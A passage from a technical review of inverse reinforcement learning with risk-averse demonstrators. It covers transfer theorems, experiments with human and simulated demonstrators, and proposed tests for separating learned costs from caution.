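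Their result about dynamics is more pessimistic. If the learner's transition probabilities differ at all from the demonstrator's, no bound below 0.5 on this scale can hold for every reward. The ledge example shows why. If the chance of a fall is 0.02, adding 49 to the cost of a fall and subtracting 1 from the cost of an uneventful crossing leaves the expected cost unchanged, as does a change 1,000 times as large. If the chance is really 0.021, the larger change raises the expected cost by 50 units.

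This theorem applies directly to a pessimistic demonstrator who plans with fixed but wrong probabilities. It applies less neatly to a CVaR demonstrator, whose distorted probabilities also depend on the costs. Under the Boltzmann model, a learner can use the wrong β, and so misjudge how random the demonstrator's choices are, without changing the ranking of policies, but misjudging how the demonstrator weighs the randomness of the environment can change that ranking.

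The theorem describes the worst case for a learner that may use any reward function. If the learner can change only the fall cost, mistaking a probability of 0.021 for 0.02 raises the smallest sufficient fall cost only from about 143 to 150. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards could avoid some of their negative results, if the true reward is still allowed.

Another approach is to watch demonstrators in more than one environment. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain that demonstrations in any one environment can't reveal some changes to the reward, but demonstrations in a second can reveal most of them. They measure how much the two environments differ by the angle between their sets of undetectable changes.

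If the learned reward makes both demonstrators optimal to within ε, the loss in any other dynamics is at most a constant times ε/sin²(angle/2). This bound is about 66 times as large at an angle of 10 degrees as at 90 degrees. In one example, actions have almost no effect on the next state in either training environment, so a reward with the wrong sign fits both demonstrators almost perfectly. In a new environment where actions matter, a planner using this reward avoids the state it should seek.

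In one experiment, two simulated demonstrators acted on a six-by-six grid, each with wind from a different direction. Stronger wind made their environments differ more, and the learned rewards then transferred better to a new wind direction. However, these demonstrators maximized expected reward plus an entropy term, so the wind affected which rewards could be inferred from the data but not how much the demonstrators disliked bad outcomes.

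Villin and colleagues later extended this approach by letting the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. After an initial round through all the available environments, the learner chooses those where a demonstration is expected to reveal the most about the reward. They prove that the largest loss in any of the available environments then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. For any other dynamics, the bound has an additional term for aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations do not reduce this term.

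Their experiments also give a reason to doubt rewards learned from a single environment. With 100 demonstrations from one of ten varied random environments, a standard IRL method had a worst-case loss of 0.24 across 1,000 new environments. Copying the demonstrator's actions did slightly better, at 0.20, although transfer is supposed to be the advantage of learning a reward. Actively choosing the environments reduced the loss to 0.13.

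Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, like Villin and colleagues, add an error term that more data cannot shrink, to account for demonstrators who are not quite optimal. Villin and colleagues also require such a demonstrator to follow the optimal noisy policy for the same reward in every training environment, and that reward must be close to the true one. This condition allows for a person who is slightly wrong about the goal, or whose choices are more random than the learner assumes.

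The guarantee can also cover some cautious behavior. On ledges where the chance of a fall is at most α, a CVaR demonstrator always acts as if the fall cost were 1000, so a single reward explains the behavior, apart from choice noise. But that reward is not close to the true one, and the guarantee would apply to the inflated costs.

The helmsman fails the requirement when the training environments differ in wind, because the effective weight q̃ then differs too. A learner that fits one gain to equal amounts of data from wind variances of 0.5 and 0.8 would estimate a gain of 0.75, which corresponds to q = 3. More demonstrations would make this estimate of q more precise but no closer to the true value of 1, and the learner would mispredict the demonstrator in both training winds.

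## What experiments with human and simulated demonstrators found

The failures in new environments described so far come from calculations. Most experiments have measured how well a risk-neutral learner predicts a biased demonstrator, or recovers that demonstrator's costs, in the same environment as the demonstrations, which is an easier test. A few have applied learned costs in a new environment, but their demonstrators were not risk-averse.

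### Ten people behind an erratic driver

Singh and colleagues ran the most detailed test with people, using a driving game. Participants used a steering wheel and pedals to follow a simulated car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car held its speed, accelerated or braked (probability 0.3 each), or changed lanes (probability 0.1). After a minute of practice, each person drove for about a minute to supply training data and about another minute to supply test data, which the researchers divided into 51 segments of 1.5 seconds.

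They fitted two models to each person. Both plan two maneuvers ahead and choose among the same short driving sequences with Boltzmann noise. The risk-neutral model uses the true probabilities of the leader's maneuvers. The risk-sensitive model also learns a range of possible weights for each maneuver, and evaluates each plan using the worst weights in that range.

The risk-sensitive model predicted the gap between the cars better than the risk-neutral model for all ten participants, with errors 2.6% to 22.0% lower (10.6% on average). The largest improvement was for participant 2, who stayed about six car lengths (25 m) behind the lead car. The model inferred that this driver gave braking by the lead car a weight of 0.5 to 0.85. The two models did about equally well for participant 4, who followed at about three car lengths and seemed close to risk-neutral.

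Singh and colleagues also compared the cost weights that the two models inferred for participants 2 and 5. Each model's weights sum to one, including two weights for the car's sideways position that the table leaves out.

| What the weight penalizes | Participant 2, risk-sensitive | Participant 2, risk-neutral | Participant 5, risk-sensitive | Participant 5, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap under 2.5 m | 0.0918 | 0.0466 | 0.0748 | 0.1884 |
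| Gap over 2.5 m | 0.5174 | 0.5589 | 0.6354 | 0.2313 |
| Difference in speed | 0.0993 | 0.1052 | 0.1864 | 0.3170 |
| Abrupt changes in acceleration | 0.2352 | 0.2330 | 0.0562 | 0.0624 |
| Ratio of the first weight to the second | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

For participant 5, the risk-neutral model's weight on following too closely was 2.5 times as high as the risk-sensitive model's. The ratio of that weight to the weight on dropping back, which corresponds to the detour, was almost seven times as high. This looks like cost inflation. But for participant 2, for whom modeling risk attitude helped most, the risk-neutral model's weight on following too closely was only half the risk-sensitive model's, and the other weights hardly differed.

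Neither change fits the rule from the ledge example, which multiplies the cost of an outcome by q/p. Participant 2 weighted braking at 1.7 to 2.8 times its true probability, so the rule would raise the penalty on small gaps, but the fitted weight was lower. The risk-sensitive model inferred that participant 5 gave braking far too little weight, so the rule would lower that penalty, but the fitted weight was higher.

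One likely reason is that the same few features describe what happens after every maneuver, as walking did on the rockfall route, so the learner cannot scale each outcome's cost separately. A minute of driving may also have been too little data to determine the weight of the penalty on gaps under 2.5 m, which would rarely have applied because Participant 2 stayed so far back.

A risk-neutral learner that cannot express caution as a cost can still treat it as noise. At one point, the gap between participant 2 and the leader fell below four car lengths. The risk-sensitive model assigned a probability of about 0.89 to braking, and the driver did brake. The risk-neutral model spread its prediction over many paths, including some that closed the gap further. Yet participant 2's learned costs did not show an unusually high penalty on close following. Misreading a driver's risk attitude can therefore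 lead to diffuse or wrong predictions even when it does not inflate the learned costs.

The learned costs can also lead a planner to run into the leader rather than follow it as participant 2 did. According to the formulas for the features, the risk-neutral weights for participant 2 give a gap of six car lengths a cost of about 0.40 at any moment, and a gap of zero a cost of about 0.09. The risk-sensitive weights give 0.37 and 0.17, so modeling risk attitude did not solve this problem. The features treat 2.5 m as the ideal gap for everyone, and only the weights vary from person to person.

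The risk-sensitive model did clearly worse than the risk-neutral one in four of participant 2's segments, for example by predicting braking about 1.5 seconds too early. Singh and colleagues attribute this to slight overfitting and note that the cars were five or six lengths apart each time, so little was at stake.

Participants were not told the probabilities, so participant 2 may have been pessimistic about the leader's braking or unsure of the odds rather than risk-averse. The probabilities were also the same in training and testing, so the experiment is good evidence that a risk-neutral model predicts some people worse in a familiar setting, but it does not test transfer to a new one.

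### Simulated demonstrators who avoid risk

With simulated demonstrators, researchers can choose the risk attitude. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* did this with simulated robots that run or hop. In one task, a robot called HalfCheetah had a 10% chance of a penalty of 70 at each step it ran above a certain speed. The researchers trained demonstrators to maximize a CVaR objective and gave each learner ten demonstrations.

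The demonstrator scored 3,540 on this task, and the researchers' own method, which plans with CVaR, scored 3,469. ValueDICE, a risk-neutral method, scored 1,259, less than the 2,828 scored by a learner that simply copied the demonstrator's actions. The researchers attribute ValueDICE's low score to its risk-neutral objective.

This is only part of the explanation. In a version of the task without random penalties, where risk attitude should hardly matter, ValueDICE achieved 41% of the demonstrator's score, compared with 36% in the risky version. For a walking robot, the figures were 59% and 54%. The difference was large only for a hopping robot, at 87% and 29%. The two versions also used different demonstrations, so even that difference may have other causes.

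A comparison between variants of their own method is cleaner. On a scale where the worst variant scores 0 and the best scores 1, the learner scored 0.22 when it matched only the demonstrator's average return and 1 when it compared the whole distribution of returns. All these scores come from the environment in which the demonstrator acted.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related learner, which infers rewards from comparisons instead of demonstrations. Simulated users chose between pairs of actions for a robot moving among pedestrians, and each action had 50 equally likely outcomes. Some users followed prospect theory, which models people as giving rare outcomes too much weight and minding losses more than they enjoy gains. In the stronger of two versions, if the worst of the 50 outcomes is a loss, it gets a weight of about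 0.14 instead of 0.02, and a loss counts three times as much as an equal gain.

With these users, a learner that assumed expected utility kept making poor choices as the number of comparisons grew, while one that assumed prospect theory steadily improved. With risk-neutral users, the expected-utility learner did better, because the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters made learning less efficient.

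The measure Tung and colleagues use cannot by itself confirm their interpretation that the first learner distorts the reward. It uses the user's own valuation to compare the action the learned model picks with the one the user would pick. On the ledge, a risk-neutral planner with exactly the right costs still made choices the demonstrator would reject, so a learner with perfect reward weights could also score badly on this measure. The test used scenes the learner had not seen, but Tung and colleagues report no change in how likely the hazards were.

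### Recovering known rewards from a pessimist

Experiments with human drivers can check predictions but not inferred costs, because nobody knows a driver's true costs. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated demonstrators whose rewards they had set. They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward settings. The learner used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each setting after watching 3, 15 or 30 steps.

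Among the biases they simulated, pessimism is the closest to risk aversion. A pessimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by

exp(ω × value),

where ω is negative and the value includes future rewards, and then rescales the results to sum to one. On the ledge, ω = −0.025 turns the 0.02 chance of a fall into a weight of about 0.2, the same as for the demonstrator who uses CVaR at α = 0.1. The two differ elsewhere. If the true chance is 0.1, the pessimist's weight is about 0.58 and the CVaR demonstrator's is 1.

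Chan and colleagues measured the learner's log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward setting. If all 64 settings are equally likely at first, the loss before any demonstrations is about 4.2. Across the biases they studied, wrongly assuming a noisily rational demonstrator raised the loss far more than the biases themselves did when the learner modeled them correctly. The wrong model could leave the learner with a higher loss than if it had ignored the demonstrations. They report this for biased demonstrators in general, not for pessimists alone.

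A calculation for the ledge shows how this can happen with a cautious demonstrator. Suppose the true cost of a fall is 100, and the learner initially assigns equal probability to costs of 100 and 1000 and uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The model predicts the safe path on only 27% of trips if the cost is 100, but on almost every trip if it is 1000. After ten safe trips, the learner assigns the true cost a probability of about two in a million, and its log loss has risen from 0.7 to 13. Further safe trips make the learner more confident in the wrong cost.

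A bias can also make demonstrations more informative if the learner models it correctly. In the random environments, every bias except one had some setting that led to better inference than a fully rational demonstrator. For example, if a fall from the ledge has a cost of either 10 or 100, a risk-neutral walker crosses in both cases, so the learner can't infer the cost from the choice. The CVaR demonstrator puts the cost of the ledge at 7 in the first case and 25 in the second, so it crosses only in the first. A learner that knows the demonstrator's α can tell the two cases apart after one trip.

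Chan and colleagues found similar results in a grid world with slippery ice, where falling into a hole gave a reward of −10. Near a hole, a rational agent moved away from it regardless of which goal was worth more, while an optimistic agent risked falling in and headed for the better goal.

The exception was their version of loss aversion. It replaces each reward r with log(1 + r) if r is positive and with −c × log(1 + |r|) if r is negative, where a larger c means more loss aversion. The agent then maximizes the expected sum of these new rewards, so it is a risk-neutral agent with a different reward function and does not represent caution about risk. A risk-neutral learner that could choose any reward function could represent this agent without error, and the altered rewards would still predict its behavior when the probabilities changed. Chan and colleagues' learner could choose only among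 the 64 original settings, so its model of this agent was still misspecified.

This kind of loss aversion can make someone bolder. On the mountain every reward is negative, so c multiplies all of them and doesn't affect the choice. The logarithm shrinks the cost of a fall much more than the cost of walking. If the costs of walking and falling come in separate steps, this agent crosses the ledge when the chance of a fall is below about 0.088, whereas a risk-neutral walker with the true costs crosses only when it is below 0.03.

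### How much error a slightly wrong model causes

No model of human behavior is perfect, so the results of Chan and colleagues might cast doubt on whether rewards can be learned from people at all. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that a small error in the model can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. For continuous actions, they constructed demonstrators who differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but lead the learner to a very wrong reward. These demonstrators deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the data set, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

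Their positive result limits the average squared error in the reward parameters to

(2/c) × divergence.

The divergence measures how far the demonstrator's choice probabilities are from those the model predicts under the true reward. The constant c describes how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. In the proof, the learner picks the wrong reward because it fits better than the true one, but the improvement in fit can't exceed the divergence. If the fit worsens at least as sharply as c requires, this limit on the improvement also limits the distance between the two rewards.

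This guarantee is weak for rare hazards. With β = 1, raising the fall cost by 1 raises the expected cost of the ledge by only 0.02, so c is at most 0.0001. The cautious walker always takes the safe path, but the model gives that path a 27% chance under the true costs, so the divergence is about 1.3. The bound then allows a squared error of at least 26,000, or an error of about 160 in a fall cost of 100. The actual bound is much looser, because c must hold over the whole range of possible costs, and the fit barely changes with the fall cost when that cost is high. In this example, the ceiling on c is proportional to the square of the fall probability, so halving that probability makes the bound at least four times as loose.

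Hong and colleagues also tested a demonstrator in a grid world with lava who underestimated a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction. Such a demonstrator is the opposite of cautious and walks past hazards to reach a distant goal, which can make the goal look more valuable than it is. In another experiment, they recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-optimal play misjudged where the pad was.

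In all these experiments, the error in the learned reward shrank as the model came closer to the demonstrator's real behavior, and small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward. This is encouraging for biases like these, but none of the demonstrators was risk-averse, and the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the pad. Hong and colleagues also did not measure how well the learned rewards worked in other environments. They note that some environments can magnify a small error in the reward, so they could not guarantee performance in an unknown environment.

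### Penalties and constraints in new environments

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, transferred the constraints they had learned to new settings. Their demonstrators are risk-neutral, and each one maximizes expected reward while keeping the expected number of visits to certain cells below a threshold. The demonstrators have different reward functions but share these limits.

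Lindner and colleagues compared two ways of learning from demonstrators who respected the same limits. Three versions of IRL turned the limits into a penalty on the reward, and one of these was given each demonstrator's true reward. Their own method learned constraints. Any mixture of policies that respect the limits on average also respects them on average, so the planner may use any policy whose average visits match a mixture of the demonstrated policies. They also tested a learner that copied the demonstrators' policies exactly and chose the best one for each new task.

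The tests used 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells, 10 restricted cells and four limits. The researchers repeated each test with 100 random seeds. To change the dynamics, they lowered the chance of a random action from 0.2 to zero.

| Test | Learned penalties | Learned constraints | Copied policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same goals and dynamics | Many violations, but closest to safe | Safe | Safe |
| New goals | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
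| New dynamics | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |

The penalties caused violations even without transfer. Suppose a risk-neutral walker may cross the ledge on at most one trip in four. The true cost is 7 for the ledge and 8 for the safe path, so the walker crosses as often as the limit allows. A learner that doesn't account for the limit can explain this mixture only if both routes cost the same, so it adds a penalty of 1 to the ledge. A planner with this penalty is indifferent between the routes and may cross on every trip. Lindner and colleagues prove that some tasks have this problem whatever reward the IRL method returns.

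The problem gets worse when the learned penalty is transferred to a new task. If the safe path costs 20, the same walker still crosses on one trip in four, but a learner would now need a penalty of 13 to explain this. A planner that kept the old penalty of 1 would cross every time. Lindner and colleagues prove that there may be no single penalty that explains two demonstrators who share a limit but have different rewards.

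Lindner and colleagues saw a similar failure in a driving simulator. They learned from cars that turned left or right at an intersection, then tested a car that had to go straight. In a separate test, they replaced defensive drivers in the surrounding traffic with aggressive ones. The policies based on penalties usually avoided crashes but violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. Violations became much more frequent with the new goal, which they suggest was probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

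The learned constraints kept the car safe in both tests, but the method needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When it could not find a policy that met the constraints, it left the car stopped before the intersection.

A penalty can clearly fail when goals or dynamics change, but this experiment does not show how a penalty learned from a risk-averse demonstrator would fail. The walker with a limit crosses on at most one trip in four, however long the detour becomes, whereas the cautious demonstrator crosses every time once the safe path's cost exceeds 25.

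### The test that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have had a risk-neutral learner infer costs from risk-averse demonstrators and then use those costs after the probability of the hazard changed. The experiment with the drifting ball involved no IRL, and Villin and colleagues tested transfer only with demonstrators who were not risk-averse.

The missing test should not be hard to run in simulation. In the HalfCheetah task, for example, the chance of a penalty is a single number, 0.1, which researchers could change after the learner has inferred its costs. They could then retrain the CVaR demonstrator for comparison. Until someone does this, the size of the error in realistic tasks will remain unknown.

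## Testing a learned cost function and collecting demonstrations that settle the question

Someone who has to plan with a learned cost function before that experiment is done can run four checks, listed roughly from least to most effort. The first needs only a planner. The checks follow from the calculations for the ledge and the helmsman, and nobody appears to have validated them as a set on a real system.

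### Switching the hazard off

One test of a learned cost function is to set the probability of the accident to zero, leave the rest of the environment unchanged and plan again. In the ledge example, this produces the guard-rail environment, where solution C still takes the safe path while A and B cross. If a detour remains when nobody can fall, the learned costs contain a location penalty.

The absence of a detour is weaker evidence, because a small location penalty may not cause one. With a penalty of 2, crossing the harmless ledge would cost 7, and the walker would still cross. The safe-path length at which the plan changes is a better measure. With the hazard off, the plan changes at a length of 5 + D, where D is the location penalty. That length is 9 for solution C and 5 for a cost function without a penalty.

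A location penalty can be real, since some people dislike heights even behind a railing. Watching the demonstrator with the hazard off as well would test for this. *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation* (2025) included a similar control in a virtual-reality experiment. In the main task, people walked along a plank that appeared to be in midair, with a physical plank under their feet. In the control, the virtual plank lay on the ground. The control was meant to rule out motor learning, but the same comparison would show whether someone avoids the plank or the drop.

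### Making the accident certain

The next test is to set the probability of a fall to one. Lazzati and Metelli proved for expected utility that risk attitude makes no difference when nothing is uncertain, so a planner with the right costs should agree with the demonstrator. Under solution B, the walker would accept a route costing up to 1005 to avoid a certain fall, while the demonstrator would accept one costing up to 105. The learned fall cost is therefore ten times too high.

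For a CVaR demonstrator and a rare hazard, this ratio also indicates the demonstrator's risk attitude. It equals 1/α if the learner inferred the fall cost from the points at which the demonstrator switched routes. Solution A's ratio is only 1.6 because its fall cost is barely high enough to explain the detour, so it reflects only part of the caution.

If the learned cost is far below the demonstrator's, as in solution C, the learner has probably recorded the fall as something else. Even if the two costs agree, the learner may still have represented the caution as a location penalty. A fall cost of 100 with a penalty of 1 fits the original trips and gives the certain fall a cost of 106, which is almost right. Switching the hazard off would reveal the penalty, because the plan would change at 6 instead of 5.

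This comparison requires an outcome that people can weigh against a detour, such as a broken cup, a delay or a bruise. It gives no usable number for outcomes like death, because many people accept a tiny risk of death to save a few minutes but would take any detour to avoid certain death.

### Refitting at two levels of hazard or noise

A true cost should stay the same when the learner fits it to demonstrations at different levels of risk. The cost inferred from the helmsman fails this test, because a risk-neutral learner infers a weight of 2 on ending off center when the noise variance is 0.5 and a weight of 5 when it is 0.8. From an offset of 3, the helmsman corrects by 2 at the lower variance and by 2.5 at the higher one. If individual corrections vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, 18 corrections at each variance are enough to make this difference three times its standard error.

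The ledge case is harder. The table shows the fall cost a risk-neutral learner would infer from four demonstrators if it had exact data on when each one switched routes and had no location penalty to adjust.

| Demonstrator | p = 0.02 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, fall cost 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1, fall cost 100 | 1000 | 1000 | 500 | 100 |
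| Exponential rule with b = 0.042, fall cost 100 | 1000 | 480 | 315 | 100 |
| Risk-neutral, fall cost 100, believes any uncertain crossing has a 0.2 chance of a fall | 1000 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Refitting at probabilities of 0.02 and 0.1 would reveal the exponential rule and the fixed false belief but not CVaR. For p up to α, a CVaR demonstrator with fall cost F behaves exactly like a risk-neutral walker with fall cost F/α, so no comparison within that range can tell the two apart. At least one of the probabilities has to be above α, but the tester does not yet know α. A tester who suspects CVaR should therefore include a case where the accident is certain, if possible, because a probability of 1 is always above α.

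The inferred cost can also change when the demonstrator is risk-neutral and its true cost stays the same. Suppose a risk-neutral demonstrator with a fall cost of 1000 refuses the ledge at p = 0.005 and at p = 0.02, and the safe path costs 8 both times. A learner that reports the smallest sufficient cost would infer 600 from the first refusal and 150 from the second. Both refusals are consistent with any cost of 600 or more, so they are no evidence of caution. The test should therefore be whether any single cost function fits both sets of demonstrations about as well as two separate ones do.

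A location penalty will usually also change with the accident probability, even if the demonstrator is risk-neutral. If the true cost of a fall is 100 and the learner has no fall feature, the penalty must be 2 at p = 0.02 and 10 at p = 0.1. This change is not evidence of the demonstrator's risk attitude.

### Comparing errors in high-risk and low-risk moments

Existing recordings often mix calm and dangerous moments, so a tester can look for the same pattern without new demonstrations. The tester can divide the moments into two groups by how widely outcomes vary under the true dynamics, then compare the model's errors between the groups. Dividing them by learned cost would be circular, since that cost may be inflated.

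The test should keep the sign of each error. From an offset of 3, the learner that fitted a single gain of 0.75 to both winds predicts a correction of 2.25, which is 0.25 too much in the weaker wind and 0.25 too little in the stronger one. These errors average to zero, and a single accuracy score would not distinguish them from random variation.

If the model predicts too little caution in dangerous moments and too much in calm ones, this suggests that the learner has averaged a changing response into a fixed cost. Caution can also show up as noise, as it did with the most cautious driver in Singh and colleagues' game, so it helps to compare the probability the model gives to the demonstrator's actual choices in dangerous and calm moments. People may also pay more attention when they are in danger, which would change their behavior without changing their risk attitude. This check is therefore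 better at detecting a problem than at explaining it.

### Choices without uncertainty, then choices with it

New demonstrations can separate costs from caution if they are collected in two stages. In the first, the demonstrator chooses between options with certain outcomes. Risk attitude cannot affect these choices, so they determine the costs. With those costs fixed, choices between options with uncertain outcomes then determine the risk attitude.

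Suppose the walking costs are known and the demonstrator uses CVaR at an unknown α. In the first stage, the ledge has collapsed, so a fall, with cost F, is certain. The demonstrator accepts the drop when the only other route costs 150, so 5 + F ≤ 150. The demonstrator refuses it when the other route costs 90, so 5 + F ≥ 90. F is therefore between 85 and 145.

In the second stage, the safe route costs 8 and the ledge carries a small chance of a fall. The demonstrator takes it at p = 0.002 and refuses at p = 0.004, so

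5 + 0.002 × F/α ≤ 8 and 5 + 0.004 × F/α ≥ 8.

These two choices put F/α between 750 and 1500. If the fall cost F is known to be 100, α is between 0.067 and 0.133. If F is known only to be between 85 and 145, α is between about 0.057 and 0.193. A risk-neutral learner given only the second stage would estimate a fall cost of 750 to 1500, when the true value is 100.

Few people can judge the difference between 2 and 4 falls in a thousand, so it is easier to hold the probability of a fall at 0.02 and change the length of the safe route. The demonstrator refuses the ledge when the safe route costs 24 and takes it when the safe route costs 26, so F/α is between 950 and 1050. Together with the first stage, this puts α between about 0.081 and 0.153. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the fall cost F, so the next question should be another one about a drop that is certain to happen.

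A demonstrator who follows the exponential rule with b = 0.042 and has a fall cost of 100 would make the same four choices, so these answers do not show that CVaR is the right rule. A choice between a ledge with p = 0.3 and a safe route that costs 85 would distinguish the two rules. Any CVaR demonstrator consistent with the four choices assigns this ledge a risk-adjusted cost of 90 or more and takes the safe route, while the exponential demonstrator assigns it about 77 and crosses.

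The second stage also assumes that the demonstrator knows the odds. A demonstrator with the same fall cost who overestimates the chance of a fall could give the same answers. The experimenter should state the probabilities and ask the demonstrator to repeat them, or let the demonstrator see enough outcomes to learn them.

### One environment and many

Lazzati and Metelli prove that demonstrations from a single environment do little to determine a utility, even when the learner knows the rewards and has only the utility to infer. The earlier example, in which two utilities explain the same choice but imply different choices once the probabilities change, comes from their Proposition 4.1.

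Proposition 4.2 shows that changing the rewards can have the same effect. In the training environment, the demonstrator prefers an even chance of 0 or 1 to a gamble with a 90% chance of 0.5 and a 10% chance of 1.5. Two utility functions both explain this preference. They differ only in the value of a return of 1, which is 0.9 under the first and 0.8 under the second. With new rewards, the choice is between an even chance of 0.5 or 1.5 and a 90% chance of 1. The first function favors the 90% chance, with an expected utility of 0.81 against 0.80, while the second favors the even chance, with 0.80 against 0.72.

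Proposition 4.3 concerns imitation in the original environment. A demonstrator takes a guaranteed 0.5 over a 9% chance of 1. Under one utility function consistent with this choice, the two options are equal, so a planner using it may gamble every time. Under another consistent utility function, gambling loses 1 unit on a scale from 0 to 2. Copying the demonstrator's action would have avoided this loss.

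Proposition 4.4 is about using a learned utility to judge other behavior. If someone always chooses a guaranteed return of 2 over a guaranteed return of 1, their choices don't show whether they value the return of 1 at 0.1 or 1.1. Two utilities that fit the demonstrations perfectly can therefore differ by a full unit in how they value the same policy.

Proposition 4.5 shows that the learner can identify the utility exactly if it sees every deterministic optimal policy under every possible dynamics and reward, and there are at least three states, two actions and two steps. The proof uses a method from economics called the standard gamble. The demonstrator chooses between a certain return and a gamble between a better and a worse one, and the experimenter varies the probability q of the better return until the demonstrator is indifferent. At that point, the utility U of the certain return equals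 the gamble's expected utility.

Lazzati and Metelli fix the scale so that U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H, where H is the number of steps and also the largest possible return. They first find U(1) from three gambles:

U(1.5) = q₁H + (1 − q₁)U(1)

U(1) = q₂U(1.5) + (1 − q₂)U(0.5)

U(0.5) = q₃U(1).

For example, suppose H = 2 and the demonstrator's utility is the square root of twice the return. The demonstrator is then indifferent at q₁ ≈ 0.54, q₂ ≈ 0.57 and q₃ ≈ 0.71, and solving the equations gives U(1) ≈ 1.41, the correct value. Measuring the utility of each further return takes one more gamble. A single gamble between 0 and H cannot replace these three, because both of its outcomes begin with the same rewarded action, which would have to earn the maximum in one case and nothing in the other.

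The result is a guarantee only in principle, because it assumes known rewards, error-free choices and an unlimited supply of environments. Finding q to within 0.001 takes about ten yes-or-no choices for each gamble, and people are unlikely to choose that consistently. In the ledge example, two risky choices were enough for a rough answer because CVaR has a single unknown parameter, while a utility function can have any increasing shape.

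Lazzati and Metelli also leave open how to learn rewards and utility together, which they call the most interesting and challenging version of the problem. If choices made without uncertainty are enough to recover the rewards, the utility can be learned afterwards, and the two don't have to be learned together.

For a finite number of environments, they give an algorithm that tests one candidate utility at a time. It estimates how far the demonstrations in each environment fall short of the best possible under that utility, and accepts the candidate if the total shortfall is below a set threshold. Halving the margin of error for a single candidate takes about four times as many demonstrations. A tester could use the algorithm for the refitting check. If no utility passes for all the environments combined, either the demonstrator does not have one stable utility or the assumed rewards are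 wrong.

### Designing questions that reveal caution

An experimenter with little time needs to know which environments to try first. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) let the learner set the probabilities for each question. The learner starts with a finite list of candidates, each pairing a cost function with a risk measure built from CVaRs at different levels. The list includes the demonstrator's true pair.

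A choice cannot reveal anything about caution if its outcomes have only two possible costs, because every demonstrator in this model picks the option with the lower chance of the worse one. Between two ledges of equal length and drop, for example, everyone takes the one where a fall is less likely. Cheng and colleagues therefore require at least three different costs. On the original mountain, the third is the cost of the safe path, which lies between the costs of an uneventful crossing and a fall.

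A question that compares two rare hazards is also a poor test, because cautious and risk-neutral demonstrators can make the same choice. Suppose one route has a 4% chance of an injury with cost 50, another has a 1% chance of an injury with cost 100, and they are otherwise equal. CVaR at any α of 0.04 or more multiplies both probabilities by 1/α, so a demonstrator who minimizes it prefers the second route, as a risk-neutral one would. Comparing a rare hazard with a certain cost avoids this problem.

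Cheng and colleagues prove that any two candidates lead to different choices in some environment. A second theorem extends this to infinite sequences of decisions, in which the learner must also infer how strongly the demonstrator discounts the future. The theorems assume that every state has a different cost and that the risk measure limits how much extra weight the worst outcomes can receive. This limit allows CVaR at any fixed α but excludes demonstrators who consider only the worst case.

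After each answer, the method calculates each candidate's regret, which is how much worse the demonstrator's choice would be than the best choice if that candidate were true. It then gives each candidate a probability proportional to exp(−k × total regret), where a larger k makes the probabilities shift faster. For the next question, the method picks the environment where two leading candidates differ most. It measures this difference by calculating the regret of each candidate's best choice if the other candidate were true, then multiplying the two regrets.

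On the ledge, take a risk-neutral candidate with a fall cost of 1000 and a CVaR candidate with a fall cost of 100 and α = 0.1. At p = 0.02 they agree at every length of the safe path, so the product is always zero. If the fall is certain and the other route costs S, the product is

(1005 − S) × (S − 105),

which is largest at S = 555. No uncertain fall gives a larger product. The design rule therefore arrives at the first stage of the two-stage method, a choice without uncertainty, and chooses a route cost halfway between the two valuations.

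In simulations with 36 candidates and two options per question, random questions took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the true candidate, while designed questions took far fewer. Cheng and colleagues note that nobody can expect a person to answer hundreds of questions, and that raising k to save time risks settling on the wrong candidate. They also prove that one question can be enough if the costs are known, but for ten candidates their construction needs ten options and 21 possible outcomes, and a person would probably make mistakes with so many.

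The method can converge confidently on a wrong answer when the true risk attitude is not among the candidates. In one test, the true CVaR parameter of 0.24 lay exactly between two of the 21 candidates. With designed questions, the method did not settle on a candidate at first but later converged on a neighboring one, while with random questions it never settled. Cheng and colleagues count this as an advantage of designed questions, and it is one when the nearest candidate is this close. But a user who listed only risk-neutral candidates would get an equally confident answer, with no warning that the true risk attitude might be missing. The list should therefore include several kinds of risk attitude, and the tester should check the selected candidate against new choices.

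All the demonstrators in these simulations were artificial and made no mistakes. Villin and colleagues' active method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives, but only when the demonstrators were not risk-averse.

### Demonstrations that nobody can safely collect

A guaranteed fall would settle the fall cost, but nobody should stage one on a real mountain. Even the rare hazards in the second stage become dangerous with repetition. If someone crosses a ledge a hundred times to average out random variation, and the probability of falling is 0.002 per crossing, they have an 18% chance of falling at least once.

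Simulation is one alternative. *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response* (2025) describes virtual reality as a way to give people authentic-feeling experiences that would be too dangerous to arrange. However, a person on a virtual ledge knows that no real fall will follow, so the behavior may reflect fear of heights more than the cost of an injury. Participants in the plank experiment also took more risk as they got used to the height, so a learner that pooled early and late trials would be fitting an attitude that changed between them.

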